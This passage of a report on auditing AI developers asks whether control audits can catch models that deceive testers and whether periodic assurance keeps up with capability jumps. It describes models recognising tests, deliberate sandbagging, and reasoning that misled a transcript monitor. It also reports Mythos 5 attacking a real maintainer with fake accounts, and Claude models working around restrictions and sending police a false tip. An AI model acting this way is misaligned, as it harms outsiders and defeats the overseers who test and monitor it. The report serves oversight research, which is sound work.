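The low share of negative conclusions on systemic risk is poor evidence that the risks are under control. Platforms are unlikely to be better at protecting elections than at sending notifications, but notifications are easier to audit. An auditor can take a sample of reports and check whether the company sent each reply on time and included the right information. There is no equally clear test of whether a company has done enough about a risk to an election, so auditors tend to comment on the documentation.

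A duty not to deceive users would be at least as hard to turn into a criterion that auditors can check, and a pass would be only as informative as the tests chosen to represent that duty.

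## Can an audit of controls detect a model that deceives its testers?

A model might supply false evidence that it meets a criterion, even one that an auditor can check. Auditors have long dealt with false evidence and have rules about what to take on trust and what to do when that trust proves misplaced. But most of those rules concern people who lie, and a model can mislead an auditor even when everyone at the company is honest.

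### What auditors take on trust

*The Philosophy of Auditing* (1961), by the accounting scholars Robert Mautz and Hussein Sharaf, lists eight "tentative postulates", assumptions that auditors cannot prove but need in order to work. One is that the records are free of "collusive and other unusual irregularities". Another is that a satisfactory system of internal control makes irregularities improbable. Mautz and Sharaf knew that some managers cheat, but an auditor who treated every invoice as a possible forgery would never finish. Auditors therefore start by trusting the records and investigate further when something looks wrong.

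As with the release approvals described earlier, all the paperwork can be in order even if the model behaved well only because it recognised a test. The records are then misleading, although nobody has colluded or forged anything. The assumption about controls also fails, because the test is the control, and it can run exactly as written without reducing the risk. Screening training data has a similar weakness. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a model.

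ISA 240, the international standard on fraud in audits of accounts, is less trusting than Mautz and Sharaf and tells auditors to stay sceptical even of managers who have been honest in the past. It distinguishes fraud from error by intent, and says auditors are more likely to miss fraud because the people who commit it try to hide it. A clerk who enters an invoice twice by mistake leaves both copies in the file, but a dishonest clerk forges a delivery note to go with a false invoice, and an auditor who checks that invoice may still pass it.

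For an auditor's purposes, a model deceives its testers if it behaves better when it detects a test, or if it hides an ability or aim that the test should reveal. This definition leaves open whether a model can intend anything, which philosophers dispute. The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars intended nothing, but it made the results of official emissions tests worthless by recognising each test and cleaning up the exhaust until the test ended.

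Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, can spoil a result even when it is imperfect. If a model lies in one task out of 100 and cannot recognise tests, 300 tests have a 95% chance of exposing a lie. If it recognises 95% of the tests and behaves well in those, only the other 15 can expose a lie, and the chance falls to 14%.

Auditors have three traditional remedies for concealment, and each has a possible counterpart for models:

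| Remedy | Against a dishonest employee | Against a deceptive model |
|---|---|---|
| Outside confirmation | The bank tells the auditor the balance directly | Evidence other than the model's answers, such as its training data or internal activity |
| Surprise | The auditor counts the stock without notice | Tests that look like ordinary work, or samples of real use |
| Whistleblowers | A colleague reports the fraud | The model's written reasoning, or a second model that monitors the first |

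### Evidence from behind the answers

The case for outside confirmation rests partly on an experiment at Anthropic. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim of getting high scores from the software that rates its answers during training, even where the scoring was wrong. Four teams who did not know the aim then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only send the model messages, as a customer would, and did not find it.

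This supports the idea that access matters, but four teams is a very small sample. If exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with the least access, even if access made no difference. The training data also included documents related to the hidden aim, which a search could find. An aim that arose by accident might leave no such evidence.

An auditor of controls has even less direct access to the model than the fourth team, which could question it. An auditor checking release approvals instead reads other people's reports about the model.

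The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran a harder game about deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that hides its skill at, say, planning cyberattacks could pass a safety threshold that it should fail. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the game. A "red team" prepared five models, training two to score below their real ability on some tests and leaving the other three able to do their best. It could also give any of the five harmless habits that might look suspicious. A "blue team" of three or four people had to work out which models were underperforming, and on which tests.

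In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are tools that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the underperformers and accusing all three honest models. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models. It classified two of the five correctly.

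A person who tossed a coin for each model would get at most one of the five right about 19% of the time, so these scores do not show that the methods are worse than guessing. Taylor and colleagues say the game was too small to give reliable detection rates. It does show that a capable team with access to the models can spend weeks of working time and still be wrong about most of them. The false accusations would matter as much to an assurer as the miss, because developers would have good reason to ignore a firm that issued adverse opinions on three honest models.

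The red team could train models specifically to fool the blue team, which makes the result a fair test of what a malicious developer could do. A model that picked up the same tendency by accident might be easier to catch, particularly if it discussed its plans in its written reasoning. In a simpler trial game, where the red team made only a token effort, the blue team mostly succeeded using transcripts and prompts, though it still missed one underperforming model.

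Researchers got by far the best results by training each underperforming model on a single correct answer to a question from the test, which restored its full ability every time. Some honest models improved too, so the training was better at removing underperformance than at proving it. Removing it is enough for many purposes. A financial auditor asks for a wrong figure to be corrected whether or not anybody falsified it, and a safety team mainly needs to know what the model can do.

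This finding could improve the controls. A company could require its testers to train a copy of each model briefly on every dangerous-capability test before they record a score, and an accountant could check that they did. However, the method needs questions with clear right answers, and training on one kind of test did not restore performance on another. It might also work less well on models that underperform for their own reasons. It offers no obvious help with testing honesty, where the right answers may not be available.

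Records need outside confirmation as well. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that the system under audit usually produces the evidence about itself, so even complete access to its logs does not settle what happened. Anthropic has published case studies of agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. An auditor who suspected this could compare the agent's log with one kept by the website or database that the agent contacted, much as auditors check a company's cash book against its bank statement.

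### Surprise visits

Volkswagen's software failed to hide its cars' emissions when researchers from West Virginia University put measuring equipment in the cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One car emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Maurice Chiodo, the mathematician who worries about embedded auditors getting too comfortable, told Krywko that AI auditors similarly need "to sample the model when it doesn't think that you're looking".

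It is hard to keep a model from recognising a test, because test environments contain clues. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that it had put an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw in a sealed environment on its own research platform. Despite some countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

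Models also respond differently depending on who seems to be asking. In a study published by the nonprofit lab Transluce in August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models 280 user identities, one at a time. The identities were 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 ordinary Americans. The tasks were unrelated to the user's identity, such as predicting Claude's own conduct in a dilemma, grading another answer or handling a request that might be harmful.

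The average differences were small, but some individuals had much larger effects. With famous AI people, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said, and its grades were 0.11 points out of ten lower. Claude's confidence fell by 5 points for Amanda Askell, who leads the training of its character at Anthropic, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat Askell's borderline requests as suspicious. It was 14 points more suspicious of the same requests from the linguist Emily Bender. Safety researchers made up 23 of the 280 identities and had the five largest overall effects.

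The pattern extended beyond Claude. Askell's name lowered the stated confidence of 22 of 24 models from six families, and the drop was statistically significant for 16. Zhong and colleagues found nothing clearly harmful, and a model that is more cautious with an expert is not necessarily hiding anything. Still, a model may behave slightly differently for an evaluator who logs in with a METR or Anthropic work address than for a customer.

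The simplest remedy is for evaluators to act like mystery shoppers, using ordinary names and addresses and repeating some tests under several identities. A company could require this, and an auditor of controls could easily check that testers comply. But a false name removes only one clue that it is a test, and OpenClaw apparently found many others.

It has also become harder to tell when a model has noticed whom it is talking to. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. In the Transluce study, Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned whom it was talking to in 30% of these reasoning traces, and the Chinese model GLM-4.6 did so in 64%. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3%, although their behaviour still shifted. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63%. An evaluator who relied on these mentions might wrongly conclude that newer models had stopped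 noticing.

Sampling real use avoids the problem of building a convincing test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* gives a good reason to do it. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview's alignment before staff began using the model widely as an agent. The most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored use inside the company. An auditor would have usefully confirmed that the review took place, but the monitoring revealed the problem.

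Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling real interactions "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen". A surprise stock count has the same limit, because it finds the theft after the goods have gone. Checking after the fact is acceptable for tyres, and perhaps for a chatbot that flatters its users, but it would be a poor way to learn that a model can help build a weapon.

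### Interviews, informers and the July attack

Of the 1,921 fraud cases in the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2024 report, tips exposed 43% and external auditors 3%. Volkswagen's engineers knew what their software did, so one of them could have told the authorities. If a model learned during training to deceive its testers, perhaps no human knows. The model's own answers and written reasoning may then be the closest thing to a tip. An attack by one of Anthropic's models in July 2026 is the best evidence yet on how far to trust either.

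On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the institute's research systems during a cybersecurity exercise. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says they contained the incident within about an hour. The institute had run the exercise 122 times with several models, and in ten runs an agent had acted against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those ten runs to Claude Mythos 5, which was used in 43 of the 122.

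In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the exercise. It created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. In its reasoning, it called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were part of the simulation. The attack caused no real-world harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the attack in a simulation with no internet access, starting just before the model submitted the code. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Then they either let the model carry on or asked it about the situation.

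With more of this information, Mythos 5 more often answered correctly that the maintainer was real, that an attack would do harm, and that it was outside the rules, but it attacked just as often. With all 16 pieces, it attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

The accountants' rule against relying on enquiry alone would help here. A tester who asked Mythos 5 about its target would have got a correct and reassuring answer, but learned little about what it would do next. Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

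The models' written reasoning was more useful than their answers, but it was still unreliable. In the runs where models attacked, the model considered harm to real people at any point in between 11% and 57% of transcripts, depending on the model. Mythos 5 also gave bad arguments for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and found that every one favoured the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training which rewards finished tasks caused it, but they lacked the information about Mythos 5's training to confirm this.

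This matters for the second kind of informer, a model that reads another model's reasoning and flags problems. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, the monitor that Anthropic ran on stored transcripts would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in a similar incident at Anthropic, because the model's false reasoning made its actions look acceptable. An accountant could confirm that the monitor was running and that someone reviewed its alerts. But to find out whether it catches such cases, somebody has to test it on them, as AISI's red team now does with frontier AI companies' internal monitors.

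### A low score with two explanations

AISI then built 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises to test whether the attack was a one-off. In each, after several failures, the model had the chance to attack someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models tried in at most 1% of runs, and two of them never did.

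Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5, with a rate of 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of alignment, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement came from better conduct and how much from better recognition of tests, though in a release file the result would look like an excellent reason to approve the model.

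A score of zero can also mislead if the auditor doesn't know why the model stopped. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but when it stopped short, its reasoning showed that this was mainly because of practical obstacles, such as trouble opening an account. It might do worse where attacks are easier. Opus 5 usually stopped because it judged an attack harmful or out of bounds, which is much better evidence of good conduct if its stated reasoning is accurate. An auditor who saw only the scores, 0% for GPT-5.5 and 1% for Opus 5, would wrongly prefer GPT-5.5.

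Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning stated in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it thought nobody could be hurt. This partly excuses the attacks, but they still broke the rules of the exercise. Mythos 5 also called its victims simulated, but they were real. AISI therefore advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

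These results come from cybersecurity exercises run with the models' usual cyber safeguards switched off, so the percentages do not describe ordinary use. In July, however, UK AISI reported some cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capabilities. A company or auditor that accepts a score from such an evaluation without checking for cheating may be measuring cheating as well as skill.

### What an audit of controls could have caught

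Controls still matter. The model's conduct was only one of the things that went wrong in the July attack. AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet, as was its standard practice at the time, and without that connection Mythos 5 could not have reached the maintainer. Staff discovered the attack by watching the network, not through a test for deception. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. Checking controls of this kind is familiar work for accountants.

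Anthropic's own disclosures show how much such an auditor might find. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes Claude models using a basic software flaw to run commands on other people's servers, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, and working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Most of the cases fit a pattern it calls "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping.

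In one test, Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a false tip. It claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had forbidden Claude to log in, buy anything or send anything destructive, but had set no rule against filling in forms.

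According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it. The police heard about it nine days later, on 7 October. Their system had marked the tip as spam, so no detective spent time on it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the police's statement that technology companies must prevent such submissions.

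An accountant with no knowledge of machine learning could have questioned almost every step. They could have asked why a test involving random websites needed the power to submit forms, who read the logs and how soon, and who had to tell an affected outsider and by what deadline. If the company had no rule, the auditor could report a flaw in the design of its controls. If it had a rule that logs be read within a week, a 72-day delay would be a serious exception.

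The same auditor could have tested whether supposedly sealed environments were cut off from the internet. In four other incidents, Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations built by a single partner. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. To check this, an auditor needs only to try loading an outside web page from the test machine.

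The search for these incidents also had the kind of gap that accountants are good at finding. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while collecting files for METR, the outside evaluator, Anthropic discovered a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. They contained a fourth incident, which was seven months old. An auditor would have asked for an independent list of all the test runs, perhaps from network or billing records, and compared it with the scanned transcripts.

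Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. The search was thorough, and finding the known incidents again is a useful check on it. But the transcripts also came from Claude models, so the reviewer may share their blind spots. An auditor could ask people to read a random sample of the transcripts that Claude had cleared.

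Since then Anthropic has added controls that are easy to test. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one, a classifier that monitors for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. An auditor could stage a harmless escape attempt at an inconvenient hour and time the person's response. Anthropic has also switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

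These checks look more obvious in hindsight than they were. Before July, an auditor who compared AISI's practice with its policy would have found internet access switched on, as intended, and might have recorded that the control worked. Somebody first had to realise that the policy itself was dangerous. A good auditor might have realised this by asking what the worst outcome would be if a model ignored its instructions, but neither SOC 2 nor ISO 42001 requires auditors to ask that about every test environment.

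Anthropic also said it was changing its training to reduce misbehaviour. An auditor of controls could confirm that Anthropic made the change, but would need new tests of the model to learn whether the change worked. The model might recognise those tests too.

### Where the line falls

An audit of controls cannot by itself detect a model that deceives its testers. It can show whether the company used the best available methods to look for deception, and whether a deceptive model would have been able to do damage. Studying the model directly can reveal more, although the sandbagging game shows how often this may still be wrong.

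| An audit of controls can establish | Direct study of the model has to establish |
|---|---|
| Whether testers examined the released version before approval | Whether the model recognised the tests |
| Whether testers used ordinary identities and trained the model briefly before scoring its abilities | Whether those precautions revealed how it really behaves and what it can do |
| Whether test environments were sealed, and who authorised any exception | What the model would do if it got out |
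| Whether monitors ran and people read the alerts | Whether the monitors catch a model whose reasoning makes its actions look acceptable |
| Whether the company searched all its transcripts and reported incidents on time | Whether the model has tendencies that have not yet caused an incident |

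## Can periodic assurance keep up with capability jumps?

An assurance report on an honest model can still go out of date if the model's successor can do much more. A capability jump is a gain in what models can do that is larger or faster than the assurance process allowed for. Most assurance follows a calendar. A SOC 2 Type 2 report covers a period of months, an ISO certifier visits once a year, and AIUC-1 calls for new tests of an agent at least every quarter. AI companies release models on a different schedule, and much more often.

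### One company's 2026

Anthropic's *Release notes* list eight model launches between 5 February and 1 September 2026. The company also gave selected organisations a preview of its Mythos model in April, and launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Anthropic holds SOC 2 reports and an ISO 42001 certificate for its commercial products. Suppose its SOC 2 auditor examined January to June 2026, the same months that OpenAI's report covered a year earlier. If older models stayed in service, the 181-day period would have included each model for this long:

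| Launch in 2026 | Model | Days in service, January to June |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Opus 4.6 | 146 |
| 17 February | Sonnet 4.6 | 134 |
| 7 April | Mythos Preview (selected organisations) | 85 |
| 16 April | Opus 4.7 | 76 |
| 28 May | Opus 4.8 | 34 |
| 9 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 4 for Fable 5 |
| 30 June | Sonnet 5 | 1 |
| 24 July | Opus 5 | 0 |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 0 |
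| 9 November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 0 |

The report's period includes only four days of Fable 5 because Anthropic suspended the model on 12 June, after the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and restored it on 1 July. A customer who read this report in December and used Fable 5.2 would be relying on an opinion about a period that ended more than four months before that model launched. Companies often cover such gaps with a "bridge letter", in which management states that its controls have not materially changed since the period ended. The auditor does not sign the letter, and even if the controls are unchanged, it gives little assurance about a model that has changed.

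For many controls, the timing of assessments hardly matters. A rule about which employees can read customers' data works the same way for Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.2. Carahsoft's *TX RAMP Level 2 Certification* (2026) records a Texas certificate granted to Claude on 9 April. It describes the production environment that handles customers' requests, which can stay in use through several models. Timing matters much more for controls that depend on what a model can do, such as a safety test before release.

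The other two schemes also have gaps. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* has shown the ISO 42001 certificate since 21 October 2025. If the certifier's first yearly visit came in October 2026, nine of the ten launches in the table would have happened between the listing and the visit. If a business's AI agent always ran on the latest Opus model, AIUC-1 tests on 1 April and 1 July would cover Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 but miss Opus 4.7. According to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), certification usually takes four to eight weeks. A six-week assessment that began on the day Opus 4.7 launched would have finished on the day Opus 4.8 replaced it.

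The business could avoid this by staying on the version it had tested. According to the *Claude Fable 5* page, that model is a legacy version, which Anthropic promises not to retire before 9 June 2027. This helps careful customers, but it also means several generations of models run side by side, which is another reason for a report to name the models it covers.

### Models at work before release

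Staff at AI companies use new models before customers do, so a capability jump will often appear first in internal use, where a model may have access to the company's own code and research. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes engineers using the new models before release to complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. A SOC 2 report could leave this work out, because management can limit the examined system to the service customers buy.

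Embedded evaluators can see more of this, but they also take time to publish. Anthropic's August risk report assessed the models the company had on 15 July. METR's review of part of that report appeared 113 days later, on 5 November. Anthropic launched Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 in the meantime, and Fable 5.2 four days after the review.

### Gains that forecasters missed

Slow assurance would be less of a problem if assurers could predict what the next models would do. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts from the previous 18 months, including Todd's own. In 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026,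 but models reached 53% by the end of 2025. Most other forecasters had expected even less progress.

Todd gives a partial explanation that matters for setting safety thresholds. When a low score improves at a steady rate, it tends to double with each step, so going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Five doublings would take a reassuring-looking score of 2% on a dangerous task to 64%.

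Forecasters sometimes do well over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median forecasts with the results at the end of 2025. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The largest miss was in an area that matters for safety. The median forecast for Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, was 20 percentage points too low.

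The next rise in hacking ability came quickly. Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and announced Mythos Preview two months later. When UK AISI tested the models on a simulated computer network, Mythos Preview performed best, followed by Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. Within two weeks, Mozilla had used it to find and fix 271 of them in Firefox.

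The measured size of a capability jump depends on the test. In one of Anthropic's own exercises, Mythos Preview took full control of a simplified version of Firefox in 72.4% of attempts. Almost every success used the same two bugs, and without them the rate fell below 5%. A tester who had chosen other bugs might have reported a much smaller gain.

### A sound control with an old threshold

Suppose a company requires a month of outside testing for any model that beats its predecessor by ten percentage points on a hacking test. The rule works well while scores are around 40%. Once a model scores 93%, no successor can trigger the rule, however capable it is, because scores stop at 100%. An auditor who checks every release will still find that staff ran the test, compared the scores and applied the rule correctly.

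A test can also go out of date while its scores stay low. Testers might give a model one attempt at each task, while hackers have since learned to run hundreds of copies with better tools and keep the best result. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own safety policy and found that one round of evaluations had finished three days after its three-month deadline, and that some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as taking the best of several attempts. Any auditor could spot the missed deadline, but the missing techniques mattered more because they could make a model look weaker than it was. Anthropic judged that both lapses posed minimal risk.

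Anthropic then extended the interval from three months to six so that testers would not rush. Better tests are worth waiting for, but a longer interval also requires a larger safety margin. If the length of task that a model can complete doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, in six months. A company that tests twice a year therefore needs an alarm that goes off when the model is still a factor of 2.8 below the dangerous level. If the length instead doubles every two months, it grows by a factor of 2^(6/2), or 8, in six months. A model could then pass both the alarm and the dangerous level between tests, unless the company tested every three months.

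Google DeepMind's 2025 framework used an alarm of this kind, an "alert threshold" meant to warn that a model might reach a critical level before the next tests. This is a good idea, but the safety margin it provides depends on models improving no faster than assumed.

### How the professions handle change

Accountants have rules on "subsequent events", which happen after the period they examined. In company accounts, the treatment depends on what the event reveals about that period. If a customer goes bankrupt in January, the debt was probably already bad in December, so the company corrects its December figures. If a warehouse burns down in January, the December figures were right, so the company only discloses the fire. For AI, finding in August that June's model could already plan a cyberattack would resemble the bankruptcy, while launching a more capable model in August would resemble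 the fire.

ISAE 3000 requires the assurer to consider relevant events up to the date of the report. The assurer must also respond to facts that emerge later if they might have changed the conclusion. But the assurer has no duty to look for those facts after signing, so an assurer who follows these rules may still miss a capability jump.

Actuaries expect their estimates to go out of date and revalue them regularly, often every year. They commonly blend old and new experience, giving the new data a weight of *n*/(*n* + *k*), where *n* is the amount of new data and *k* sets how much new data it takes to outweigh the old. Suppose an agent used to cause 10 losses per million tasks and its new model causes 50. If *n* counts quarters and *k* is 3, the estimate will be 20 after one quarter, 26 after two and 30 after three. By then the company may have replaced the model. An actuary can discard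 the old data, but only once someone notices that the new model is different.

American bank regulators face a related problem with the statistical models that banks use to price loans and measure risk. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced the regulators' 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. Under the new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, banks generally validate a model before using it and then compare its outputs with actual outcomes. If they need a model urgently, they can limit its use or watch it more closely until validation is complete.

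This would be a sensible way to treat a new AI model, but a footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are still expected to decide on suitable controls for them. According to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), the regulators plan to ask for information on both.

Medicine has the most direct answer to frequent updates. In 2022 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration the power to approve "predetermined change control plans" for medical devices. In a plan for AI software, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what result counts as a pass, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the plan is approved, the maker can make those changes without a new application. A company whose software finds strokes on brain scans might get permission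 to retrain it on images from new scanners, as long as it still detects at least 90% of strokes. Extending the software to find tumours would need a separate approval.

An AI company could adopt a similar plan for small updates, with limits on how far scores for dangerous capabilities could rise. If a score rose past its limit, the company would hold the release until an outsider had reviewed it. Assurers could then concentrate on large changes. However, unlike a stroke detector, which performs one task, a general-purpose model performs thousands, so a plan could easily omit the capability that jumps.

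Under configuration control, engineers keep an exact record of the approved design and assess every change to it. American aviation rules class a change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on matters such as weight, strength or reliability, and as major otherwise. If a change is so extensive that the regulator would have to repeat nearly the whole investigation, the manufacturer must apply for a new type certificate.

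The method fails if the safety analysis does not keep up with the design. While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing changed a flight-control program called MCAS so that it could move part of the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. A safety analysis that Boeing had given the regulator still used the lower figure. MCAS later contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

Configuration control works best when engineers can trace which parts a change affects. They can rarely do this for a newly trained AI model, because training may alter billions of numbers at once. A cautious engineer would treat such a model as a new design and repeat most of the tests.

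### Thresholds and triggers in a current policy

Frontier AI companies have their own rules about when to test again. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets four capability thresholds: two for help with chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in positions where it could do serious sabotage, and one for AI that automates research.

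These thresholds used to have firmer consequences. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before models reached the next level. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic also says it cannot specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Leaving them unspecified avoids tying the policy to a test that may soon be useless, but it gives an auditor less to check.

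The research threshold is the most precise. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress reaches "double the rate of progress" expected without significant help from AI, and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one, so in the policy's example, a yearly ninefold gain would become an 81-fold gain.

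That rate is hard to measure even from inside the company. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main benchmark figure as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

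*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version called it plausible that the company had exceeded that factor. With so much uncertainty, nobody can name the day the company crossed that threshold. A safer rule would require action once the plausible range includes two, even if the best estimate is still lower. On METR's figures, that rule would already have applied.

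Anthropic's policy also sets out when the company must look again:

- It publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its models as of a date no more than 30 days earlier.
- It publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public.
- It publishes an extra analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

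Covering internal models is an advantage over a typical SOC 2 report. But the 30 days start only when Anthropic makes its determination. If Anthropic takes two months to decide, an auditor could judge the analysis to be on time even though it was finished 90 days after the model became dangerous. If Anthropic never decides, the model can stay out of the reports until its public release, unless Anthropic uses it for large-scale, fully autonomous research, which always requires including it.

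Anthropic will also hire an outsider about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Under the policy, this review will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Accountants are trained to do almost exactly this kind of work, but even the procedures change quickly. Anthropic lists five versions of the policy that were in force at some point between January and June 2026. An auditor would need to check the release of Opus 4.8 on 28 May against a version that was then only two days old.

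### Detecting a jump and responding to one

Most of these mechanisms help only after somebody has noticed the jump:

| Mechanism | What sets it off | Does it detect a jump? |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 period or ISO visit | The calendar | No, though it can show that the company skipped a test |
| Accountants' subsequent-events rules | Facts that reach the auditor | No, they govern the response |
| Actuarial revaluation | New data on losses | Yes, but usually after harm has begun |
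| Predetermined change control plan | A planned update | Only in the abilities that the plan measures |
| Engineers' configuration control | Any change to the design | Not by itself, but it can require the tests that do |
| Anthropic's extra risk analyses | The company's own judgement | No, they follow detection |
| Direct tests of each new model | A new model, including one for internal use | Yes, if the tests are hard enough and the model does its best |

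Continuous assurance would have to start with the direct tests. Software that checks a company's controls every hour is useful, but it could report for months that the release process was working while the tests that process relies on went out of date.

The assurer would need to learn about every new model when staff first use it, preferably from records of the company's computing use as well as from the safety team. Some tests would have to be too hard for current models, and harder ones would have to be ready before scores neared the maximum. The assurer's conclusion would name a model version and lapse when something important changed, such as the model, its tools or its access to other systems. Until the new tests were finished, the company could limit the model's use, as bank regulators suggest for models that a bank has not yet validated.

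Forecasts could supplement fixed thresholds by catching surprising results that the thresholds miss. Before each round of tests, the company and the assurer would each write down the scores they expected. If they predicted 40% to 50% on a hacking test and the model scored 70%, they would investigate even if the official threshold was 80%, as an actuary does when losses exceed a forecast. Repeated surprises would be a reason for the company to test more often.

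All of this takes people. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role's work. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took about two and a half full-time-equivalent staff for eleven weeks. Repeating it for ten launches a year would occupy about six people full-time at one company and about 36 at six companies, which is more than METR's whole staff, although later rounds would probably go faster. The study covered only one kind of risk. The workload may also grow, since Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

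## Would engineers' methods do better?

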